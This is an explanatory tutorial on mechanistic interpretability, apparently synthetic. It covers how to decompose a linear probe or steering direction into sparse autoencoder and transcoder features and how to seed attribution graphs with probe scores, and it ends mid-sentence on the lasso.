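# Decomposing a probe direction into sparse dictionary features for circuit tracing

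## Probe directions, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Two of its tools, linear probes and circuit tracing, developed more or less separately. A linear probe finds a direction in a language model's internal activity that stands for a concept, such as toxicity or truthfulness, but does not show what produced it. Circuit tracing splits the model's computation on a single prompt into small units, called features, and maps their effects on one another, nearly always to explain what produced the next word. Combining the two tools means rewriting the probe's direction in terms of features and tracing the computation backwards from there.

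### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries.

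Neither block overwrites the vector. Each block adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate. At any depth, for any token position:

residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

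Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the dot product of any fixed vector θ with the residual stream equals its dot product with the embedding plus its dot products with each attention and MLP output. A score of this kind therefore splits exactly into one contribution from the embedding and one from each block. But the split doesn't break down the contribution of a single block, so we can know that the MLP in layer 14 supplied most of a toxicity score without knowing what that MLP was responding to.

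Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, which is one reason to look for concepts along directions instead.

An attention head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and separately applies a linear map that determines what information moves. Circuit tracing accounts for the linear map well but barely accounts for the attention pattern.

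### Probe directions and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is an activation. To build one for toxicity, a researcher runs the model on toxic and harmless sentences, records the activation at one layer and token position, and looks for a vector θ, called the concept direction, along which the two groups separate. The probe score of a new activation x is the dot product θ · x. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and it can be moved without changing θ. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets the threshold at zero. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) sets it halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

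The plainest way to get θ is to subtract one class average from the other:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over examples with the concept and μ₋ the mean over examples without it. Palit and colleagues used 5,000 examples per class, took the activation at the last token and scaled the difference to length one. Their toxicity data pair each toxic sentence with a detoxified rewrite on the same topic, so the topic should mostly cancel in the subtraction. Systematic differences other than toxicity, such as the presence of swear words, remain in θ.

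Logistic regression is the main alternative. It adjusts a weight vector, θ, until the classifier's predictions fit the labels of the training activations as well as possible. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide to the boundary between them. However, if the examples also vary in some unrelated way, along a direction that overlaps with the concept's, logistic regression may tilt θ away from the concept's direction to cancel out that variation. Marks and Tegmark (2023) give this argument for preferring the difference of means in *The Geometry of Truth*. They found it about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements, and its directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

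The choice of probing method matters a lot if the goal is to explain a particular vector. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for the direction that separates cases where a model follows its system prompt from cases where it follows the user. It compared a plain difference of means, a version corrected for the spread within each class, and logistic regression. Each separated the classes cleanly, but the mean absolute cosine between their directions (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.022 for the two difference-of-means variants, 0.069 for the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 for the corrected difference and logistic regression. Two random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions have an absolute cosine of around 0.01, so the lowest of these figures is not far from chance. Accurate probes for the same concept can therefore have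 different directions, and an explanation of one θ may not apply to another.

A steering vector is a direction in its other use. Instead of taking a dot product with the activation, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to it while the model runs:

x becomes x + αθ

Steering adds αθ to an activation, where α sets the strength, and the researcher then checks how the output changes. The same difference of means can serve as both probe and steering vector. If θ has length one, the probe score at that point arithmetically rises by exactly α, but whether later layers use the change has to be tested. A direction that classifies well may steer badly.

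### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The neurons inside an MLP look like natural units for an explanation of θ. Unfortunately most of them respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Sparse dictionary learning replaces them with a much larger set of artificial units, of which only a few are active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for finding circuits, write all the common variants in one form:

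z = f(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The input h is a vector from the model, z is a list of feature activations, and ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of some target vector. Training fits the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c, while the model stays fixed. The function f sets negative values to zero, and in some variants small positive ones too, so most entries of z are zero. The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h. The dictionaries for Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer.

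Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of E, and a decoder vector, which is a column of D. The dot product of the encoder vector with the input determines how strongly the feature activates, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the output in proportion to that activation. Because the two vectors have these separate roles, they can point in different directions. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus the constant c. Expressing θ in features means finding a weighted sum of decoder vectors that approximates it.

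Some features, though not all, are easy to interpret. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) multiplied the encoder vector of one GPT2-small feature by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most of them Polish.

The variants differ in what they take in and what they try to reproduce.

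| Dictionary | Input | Target | Decoder vectors per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An activation | The same activation | One |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP | One |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The input of the MLP at one layer | Part of the MLP output at that layer and at every later one | One for each layer it writes to |

Researchers tracing circuits prefer transcoders to SAEs because a transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. Suppose a Polish-surname feature before an MLP helps activate another feature after it. With an SAE on each side, the strength of the link depends on what the original MLP's neurons are doing on that particular input. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the link's strength is the earlier feature's activation times a constant that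 Dunefsky and colleagues can compute from the weights.

This advantage seems to come with little loss of quality. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable against 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small and the measure subjective. *DifFRACT* (2026) made a stricter comparison, though on an image generator rather than a language model. It trained SAEs and transcoders of identical design to produce the same MLP outputs, the SAEs from those outputs and the transcoders from the MLP inputs. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or modestly better in all six settings.

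CLTs also reduce repetition. When a model carries a concept through many layers, per-layer transcoders tend to learn it again at each layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) show a prompt about capital cities on which per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up its Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the CLT has hidden that mechanism. Training CLTs takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

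### Reconstruction error

No dictionary reproduces its target exactly, and the difference between the true vector and ĥ is called the reconstruction error. Training trades this error off against sparsity, because a dictionary that could activate thousands of features at once would be more accurate but less useful as an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on an 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

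Errors at one layer feed into the next, so their combined effect can be larger than these percentages suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of the 18-layer model with the CLT's reconstruction, the resulting model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They made the test deliberately hard by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

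Reconstruction error measures how well a dictionary reproduces activations, so it should not be used to judge how well the dictionary expresses θ. The component of an activation along θ may be a tiny part of its total size, so a dictionary could reproduce nine tenths of the activation and still lose nearly all of that component. The uncovered remainder, which is the part of θ that the chosen features leave out, needs to be measured separately.

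### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph represents one computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each layer and position, the target, and a set of error nodes. Each error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct on that prompt. Adding these parts back makes the rebuilt model match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. An edge records the direct linear effect of one node on another. A feature's incoming edges add up to the input to its activation function, apart from any constant offset.

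Such bookkeeping works only if effects add, and in a transformer they mostly do not. Attention patterns are computed by multiplying vectors from different positions and then applying a further nonlinear step. Normalisation rescales each activation by a measure of its size, so changing one component changes the scale of all the others. In both cases a feature's effect depends on everything else present, and there is no single right way to divide a combined effect among features. Circuit tracing therefore runs the model once on the prompt, records the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and freezes them, treating them as constants. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature and the next. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting model as locally linear around the given input.

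Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model selected 1945, because that part of the computation ran through attention patterns.

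Tracing works backwards from a target called the seed. The seed is usually a next-token logit, the raw score the model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. Logits are the model's actual output, they exist for every prompt without extra training, and anyone can check an explanation of them by intervening and seeing whether the predicted word changes. By default, the library of Hanna and colleagues starts from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already holds 95% of the probability. Mathematically, the seed does not have to be a logit. With normalisation frozen, a logit is a dot product between the final residual stream and a fixed vector for that token, and a probe score has the same form at an earlier layer.

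### The toxic quotation

Palit and colleagues give an example of what a logit seed can miss. A model reads a neutral report that quotes a toxic remark from a harassment complaint, then begins a new sentence with "The platform". The model predicts a harmless next word, "removed".

An attribution graph seeded with the logit of "removed" traces what influenced that logit. It may well include features for harassment reports, online platforms and the grammar of the sentence. Features that respond to the toxic remark will appear only to the extent that they push the model towards "removed", alongside everything else that does. If the model represents the remark as toxic but makes little use of this to predict the next word, the graph will barely show it. Palit and colleagues call this a "token bottleneck" and avoid it by seeding the graph with a probe score.

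A toxicity probe has the opposite limitation. A high score on the quotation would show that toxicity can be read from the activation, but not which features put it there. They could be features for slurs, contempt, or complaints about harassment. In the last case, the probe would be partly responding to the report rather than the remark. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the probe as a monitor.

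Telling them apart takes several steps, and the order matters. The researcher first chooses which number the graph should explain, at which layer and token position. They then decompose θ into decoder vectors and measure how much of θ those vectors cover, since a graph built on a poor approximation will explain the wrong thing. Tracing the graph is worthwhile only after this check. Its error nodes show how much of the score comes from outside the dictionary. Finally, the researcher intervenes in the original model to test whether the graph explains the direction itself or only the dictionary's approximation of it.

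## Choosing what the graph should explain

"Decomposing the direction" can mean two calculations. Vector decomposition rewrites θ as a sum of decoder vectors, once for all prompts. Score decomposition divides the score θ produced on one prompt among the features active on that prompt. The two calculations can give quite different lists of features for the same θ. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so its seed has to be a score.

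### The vector and the score

Vector decomposition looks for coefficients cᵢ such that

θ ≈ Σ cᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. No prompt appears in the formula. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does this for a whole collection of steering vectors at once, by training a small sparse autoencoder on the vectors themselves. Its decoder has no constant offset, so each reconstructed steering vector is purely a non-negative combination of decoder vectors. With a dictionary trained on ordinary activations, good coefficients are harder to find. Simply running θ through the encoder can mislead, as *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues, and several algorithms fit the coefficients in other ways.

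Score decomposition starts from the activation x instead. The SAE at the probe's layer rebuilds x as Σ aᵢdᵢ + b, where aᵢ is the activation of feature i on this prompt and b is the decoder's constant offset. Let ε be whatever the SAE misses. Then, by definition,

x = Σ aᵢdᵢ + b + ε

Taking the dot product of both sides with θ (written θᵀx, which means the same as θ · x) gives

θᵀx = Σ aᵢθᵀdᵢ + θᵀb + θᵀε

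Each active feature's contribution to the probe score is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and θ. This calculation doesn't use the coefficients cᵢ or require θ to be a sum of decoder vectors.

The identity holds exactly for any dictionary, even an untrained one, because ε absorbs everything the features miss. Its exactness therefore doesn't show that the features explain the score. If θ were perpendicular to every decoder vector, every feature would contribute zero and the whole score would come from the last two terms.

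To compare the two calculations, write θ as Σ cⱼdⱼ + r, where r is the uncovered remainder. For decoder vectors of length one, the contribution of feature i becomes

aᵢθᵀdᵢ = aᵢ(cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼdⱼᵀdᵢ + rᵀdᵢ)

Suppose θ is a toxicity direction and its largest coefficient belongs to a feature for slurs. On a prompt that expresses contempt in polite language, this feature's activation aᵢ is zero, so it contributes nothing to the score and won't appear in the attribution graph. The coefficient is still valid, because the same feature may supply most of the score on another prompt. Conversely, a feature with a coefficient of zero can contribute a lot if its decoder vector overlaps with those of features with nonzero coefficients. This is likely to happen often, since a sparse fit tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest.

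Steering is different because adding αθ to the activation adds every component of θ, including those along features that are inactive on the prompt. In that case, the coefficients of θ on the dictionary features are the right thing to look at.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The best vector for reading from an activation with a probe is generally not the best vector for writing to it by steering. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example in which one sensor records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the ideal classifier has weights (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude even though the second sensor records none of the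 signal.

Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter, meaning the vector to multiply the data by. They call (1, 0) the pattern, which describes how the data change with the signal. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only on channel 1, but the noise on the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

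*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that when the data contain a signal and a distractor, the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector, because the best weights are perpendicular to the distractor.

The pattern can be computed from the filter. For a single filter w,

pattern ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of the pattern is then proportional to the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe score. In the example with correlated noise, the formula turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0). Filter and pattern agree if the entries are uncorrelated and equally variable, but correlations are the rule in real recordings and there is no reason to expect otherwise in a residual stream.

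Decoder vectors are patterns too, since each describes how the activation changes when a feature becomes active. Encoder vectors are closer to filters. This has an odd consequence when the target is a filter. Suppose a dictionary for the two sensors has a signal feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and a heartbeat feature with decoder vector (1, 1).

| θ | As a sum of decoder vectors | Score on one prompt |
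|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, −1) | 2 × signal − 1 × heartbeat | s |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 1 × signal | s + d |

The filter's vector decomposition gives the heartbeat a negative coefficient, although the heartbeat is not part of the concept. In the filter's score decomposition, the heartbeat contributes nothing. The pattern's vector decomposition leaves out the heartbeat, but the heartbeat contributes to its score. Patterns are therefore better vectors to decompose but give noisier scores to trace, so they are not always the better seeds. The heartbeat's absence from the filter's score in the first row also depends on the dictionary. With one feature per sensor, the score would consist of two contributions, s + d and −d, and a reader of the graph would have to notice that the heartbeat cancels.

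The gap between filters and patterns is large in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained logistic-regression probes to predict which copies would lead to the correct answer. Across 150 probes on two models, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99.

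The 0.99 is not very informative, because it mostly follows from the algebra. Haufe and colleagues show that for ordinary least-squares regression the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and the labels. With two classes, this covariance points along the difference of means. A reasonably accurate logistic probe should give nearly the same direction. The low cosines for the weights are more informative, because they don't follow from the algebra.

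Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found evidence in image classifiers that patterns are closer than filters to the concept itself. In *Navigating Neural Space*, they inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and used the resulting change in each image's activation as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, patterns aligned better with the true direction, while filters separated the classes better. This comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations.

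### Choosing the probe

If the aim is to audit a classifier already in use, the seed has to be that classifier's own weights, because a graph of any other vector explains a different score. If the weights cancel noise, the features involved in the cancelling belong in the explanation.

A researcher who wants to understand how the model represents the concept has more freedom, and the difference of means is usually the best starting point. It is a pattern, needs no tuning, and is stable across training samples. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five overlapping portions of the data. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar results was 0.99 for the difference of means, against 0.82 and 0.84 for the logistic weights in the two models. However, the difference of means keeps every systematic difference between the classes, including irrelevant ones.

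Logistic regression gives a filter, but training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which limits how much noise the filter can cancel. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the difference of means. Two logistic probes trained on the same examples with different penalties can therefore seed the graph with different directions. Pahde and colleagues found that filters were also sensitive to the random seed used in training, particularly when data were scarce.

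The covariance-corrected probe multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix gives a filter, a direction designed to separate the classes. It often classifies better than the plain difference, but inverting a large covariance matrix is unreliable without many examples. Palit and colleagues computed this filter only within the 200 directions of greatest variance and used it only to measure accuracy. They seeded their graphs with the plain difference of means. This is sensible, but the accuracies they report are for a different vector from the one they traced. Studies that use the same approach should also report the accuracy of the seed.

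When only a classifier's weights (the filter) are available, multiplying them by Σₓ recovers the pattern. Tracing both the filter and the pattern would be informative, because a feature that matters to the filter's score but not to the pattern's may be there to cancel noise.

### Layer and token position

The obvious layer to choose, where the probe is most accurate or where a deployed monitor runs, may come after the layer where the model builds the concept. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive blocks, so a probe may be accurate at layer 20 because a block at layer 8 wrote the concept and nothing has erased it since. Palit and colleagues therefore prefer the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply, on the grounds that the model is building the concept there. However, activations tend to get larger with depth, so part of the rise may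 be growth in scale. A safer measure would be the gap between the two classes divided by the typical size of an activation.

Layers with similar probe accuracy may also differ in their effects. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured their probes by the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The averages at layers 23, 25 and 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.795, 0.796 and 0.794. They also rotated the model's last activation before answering towards the average activation that had led to the right answer on the same question. The model's accuracy rose from 52% to 76%, 82% and 85% at the three layers. The comparison is indirect because the rotation used a separate vector for each question rather than the probe's, but it suggests that similar probe accuracy is a poor reason to treat layers as interchangeable.

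Later layers also have a drawback. The graph has to account for every block before the seed, so a later seed introduces errors from more transcoders.

Token position should be chosen with the same care. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark chose layer and position by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt containing the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city name, those over the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They interpreted the group at the end of the statement as representing its truth, and placed their probes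 on the closing punctuation. When activations were taken from the last word instead, the largest variation sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a separate cluster.

For the toxic quotation, a score at the closing quotation mark shows whether the model represents the remark as toxic. Palit and colleagues use the last token, which here is "platform". A score there shows how much of that representation remains after the neutral text resumes. A probe trained at one position may not separate the classes at another, so this should be checked before the probe is moved.

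Some probes score a whole sentence instead of a single position. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats how to reduce a sentence's activations to one vector as a design choice. If the method averages them, the decomposition still works, because the score of the average is the average of the scores. The graph then has a seed at every position, each with an equal share of the weight. If the method takes the highest score, only the position with that score needs tracing.

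### Raw or normalised activations

Researchers train many probes on standardised activations, subtracting each entry's mean m and dividing by its standard deviation σ so that a few highly variable entries don't dominate. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the features improved the alignment of filters, but patterns computed from raw activations aligned even better and did not depend on the scaling.

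Decoder vectors normally describe raw activations, so the probe has to be converted before any decomposition. Mehrafarin and Konstas divide each weight by the standard deviation of its entry:

θ = w ⊘ σ

where ⊘ means division entry by entry. The score stays the same apart from a constant, which the threshold can absorb. However, this rule is only right for vectors that read. If v is a direction to add in standardised space, the equivalent change to the raw activation multiplies each entry by σ. A difference of means can serve both purposes, and the two conversions send it in different directions. Computing it on raw activations from the start avoids the problem.

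Another option is to divide each activation by its own length, which makes the score something like a cosine. On a single prompt, this rescales every contribution by the same number, so the ranking of features stays the same, but comparisons between prompts change.

### One prompt or a pair

The zero point of a raw score is arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every activation would shift all the scores equally without changing how well they separate the classes. Palit and colleagues found that the probe for multi-step reasoning gave every test prompt a negative score, with an average of −21.44. They interpret this as an absence of reasoning signal at the final token. That may be right, but negative raw scores can't establish it, because the midpoint between the two classes may also be well below zero.

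Much of an absolute score may therefore come from things that all prompts share. Subtracting the score of a matched prompt removes a good deal of this:

θᵀx₁ − θᵀx₂ = Σ (aᵢ₁ − aᵢ₂)θᵀdᵢ + θᵀ(ε₁ − ε₂)

Here aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂ are the activations of feature i on the two prompts, and the offset b cancels. If the second prompt is the same harassment report but quotes a harmless remark, features for reports and online platforms should mostly cancel too. In the sensor example, a pair with the same heartbeat would also remove the leak from the pattern's score. A difference of means with a good pair therefore gives a clean vector and score.

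Comparing paired prompts has drawbacks. A feature that is equally active on both prompts vanishes from the difference, even if the concept depends on it. Changing the remark may also change its length or tone, and the difference will include these effects. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ may not cancel. Each prompt also has its own attention patterns and normalisation factors, so a full comparison needs two graphs with matched token positions. If no natural pair exists, a cruder substitute is to subtract the average activation over a dataset. An absolute score is still the right choice for explaining why a classifier crossed its threshold.

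| Question | What to trace |
|---|---|
| What does the direction consist of, across all prompts? | The vector θ, preferably a difference of means or a pattern |
| What does steering add to the activation? | The exact vector added |
| Why did an existing classifier flag this prompt? | The score from its own weights, converted to raw activations, at the layer and position where it runs |
| Which features carry the concept on this prompt? | The difference-of-means score, minus the score of a matched prompt |
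| Where does the model build the concept? | The difference-of-means score at the layer where it rises most steeply |

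## Writing the direction as a sparse sum of features

The aim of vector decomposition is to approximate θ with only a few decoder vectors. The coefficients cᵢ should

minimise ‖θ − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² with at most k nonzero coefficients

The weighted sum is the approximation θ̂. Checking every possible set of k features would take far too long, so practical procedures take shortcuts. These can disagree badly, even in an example small enough to work through by hand. It has four dimensions, a θ of length one and a dictionary of three features:

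θ = (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0.64)

d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)

d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)

d₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0)

No feature has a component in the fourth dimension, so no procedure can reproduce the 0.64 entry. A procedure can reproduce the other entries, but only if it gives d₂ a negative coefficient.

### Passing θ through the encoder

The quickest option is to treat θ as an activation and run it through the SAE. Suppose that in the example the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, the offsets are zero, and a feature fires only if its dot product with θ reaches a threshold of 1. The dot products are 0.6, −0.024 and 0, so no feature fires and the decomposition is empty.

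*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that an SAE encoder performs only the first step of a standard method for finding sparse coefficients. The full method starts with all the coefficients at zero and improves them over many steps. The first step takes the dot product of every decoder vector with the input and discards the small results. The encoder does this with learned weights and offsets in place of the ones the algebra prescribes. Training tunes them so that a single step works well on ordinary activations, but there is no reason to expect the same tuning to work on θ.

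Passing a steering vector directly through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't decompose it reliably, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, by Harry Mayne, Yushi Yang and Adam Mahdi. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and a layer 14 SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. Their main steering vector represented corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or modify the model. To compute it, they made two copies of each of 290 multiple-choice questions, one ending with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer, and averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter. They chose layer 14 because the vector steered best there on 50 further questions.

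They then encoded the corrigibility vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros. Any feature that fires on the zeros does so because of the encoder's offsets.

| Feature | Activation on the corrigibility vector | Activation on the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four features were among the top five for both vectors. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with steering vectors for sycophancy, hallucination, refusal, survival instinct, short-sighted reward-seeking and coordination with other AIs. Features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second every time. A researcher who looked at only one of these lists could easily have made up an explanation for why feature 4888 matters for corrigibility.

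Part of the problem is that all seven steering vectors were far shorter than typical activations, so the encoder's offsets outweighed the dot products. Making the vectors longer doesn't solve the problem, because activations also contain a default component that is present whatever the prompt. At layer 14, this component is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the encoder has a large positive offset to cancel it. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the default component from θ, and scaling θ up cannot restore it, but the encoder still adds the offset.

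The other problem is that an SAE can only add decoder vectors, whereas a difference between two sets of activations should also involve subtracting some. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the non-corrigible answers. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues also took the 100 features with the largest average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Between 44 and 58 of each 100 differences were negative. They caution that the differences are not a ground truth for the decomposition, but a count near half for every behaviour suggests that negative coefficients are normal.

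An encoder that cannot express negative coefficients may also assign spurious positive coefficients to other features. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector has a negative component along it. Feature 14004 has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 3517, so subtracting one is similar to adding the other. The encoder therefore activated feature 3517, even though it rarely fires on either kind of prompt.

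Mayne and colleagues add that both descriptions may be valid when θ is considered on its own. Adding θ to an activation where feature 14004 is active reduces that feature, while adding it to a different activation might increase feature 3517. A steering vector may therefore have no single interpretation that holds for every prompt. A probe score on one prompt is easier to interpret because we know which features are active on that prompt.

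Causal evidence also supports negative coefficients. Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, studied a steering vector in GPT-2 XL, the difference between activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They encoded both sentences and built a new vector from only the strongest features of the first. It steered much better when they also subtracted the three or five strongest features that appeared only in the second. They were not sure why, since the top three seemed to relate to the word "constantly".

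### Ranking features by cosine

Removing the offsets and thresholds from the encoder leaves only the dot products. If θ and the decoder vectors dᵢ all have length one, θᵀdᵢ is the cosine between θ and feature i. Sorting features by this cosine keeps the signs and doesn't require θ to resemble an activation.

Some researchers compare θ with the encoder vectors instead. A probe whose weights closely match a feature's encoder vector responds to similar inputs as the feature, but only decoder vectors can add up to θ.

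Ranking features by cosine similarity to the probe often finds a main feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained logistic-regression probes on Gemma-2-2B to detect the first letter of a token, and compared each probe with the encoder vectors of Gemma Scope SAEs. For every letter, only one or two features stood out.

The rest of the ranking is less reliable. In the example, the dictionary needs d₂ to reproduce the −0.48 in θ's second entry, but d₂ scores only −0.024, so anyone reading down the list would stop at d₁, which scores 0.6. The cosine between d₂ and θ is close to zero because the contributions from the first dimension (+0.36) and the second (−0.384) nearly cancel.

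This happens because the ranking compares every feature with the whole of θ, rather than with what remains after subtracting d₁'s contribution. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) makes a similar point about the encoder it proposes, which amounts to the first step of an iterative method applied to all features at once. Cosine ranking can also have the opposite problem, making θ look more complicated than it is. If the dictionary has ten near-copies of a slur feature, all ten may rank at the top.

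### Fitting coefficients to a fixed dictionary

A trained SAE's decoder vectors can serve as the dictionary without its encoder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls SAEs a weak algorithm for sparse approximation, and replaces the encoder with a stronger algorithm that works directly on the decoder vectors. Decomposing θ this way involves no encoder offset or threshold, so the first problem that Mayne and colleagues identified disappears. The sign problem may remain, depending on the algorithm.

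Non-negative sparse coding keeps the SAE's restriction that coefficients cannot fall below zero:

minimise ½‖θ − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ cᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

The penalty λ controls how sparse the answer is. With a negligible penalty, the example gives 0.6 d₁. The remainder of θ is (0, −0.48, 0, 0.64), and its dot product with d₂ is −0.384. Because this is negative, adding any positive amount of d₂ would make the fit worse, so the procedure leaves d₂ out.

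Matching pursuit allows negative coefficients and builds the sum one feature at a time:

1. Start with the remainder equal to θ.
2. Find the decoder vector whose dot product with the remainder is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that dot product to the feature's coefficient.
4. Subtract the same multiple of the decoder vector from the remainder, and return to step 2 until the list has k features.

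The absolute value in step 2 allows negative coefficients. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses the same rule to express activations as sums of other activations. In the example, matching pursuit first chooses d₁ with a coefficient of 0.6, then d₂ with a coefficient of −0.384. These are not yet the best values, because d₂ overlaps with d₁, so subtracting d₂'s component changes the best coefficient for d₁. Further steps would alternate between the two features and gradually approach 0.96 d₁ − 0.6 d₂.

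Orthogonal matching pursuit gets there in two steps. After each choice it refits all the selected coefficients together by least squares. The result is exact in every dimension the features can reach:

0.96 d₁ − 0.6 d₂ = (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0)

The coefficient of d₁ rises from 0.6 to 0.96 because it must also offset what subtracting d₂ removes from the first entry. In this decomposition, both features contribute substantially to θ, although one of them had a cosine close to zero with it.

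Gradient pursuit approximates the refitting. At each step it moves the coefficients of all the selected features along the gradient of the error, by the distance that reduces the error most. In another part of the same update, Lewis Smith recommends it because it needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. That speed helps when the algorithm has to run on every token, but ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit is fast enough for a single θ. Smith's published code forces the coefficients to be non-negative, so a researcher decomposing a probe direction would need to choose features by absolute dot product and remove the line that clips negative values.

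The lasso is the most common alternative to pursuit. It has the same form as non-negative coding but penalises absolute values, so coefficients can have either sign:

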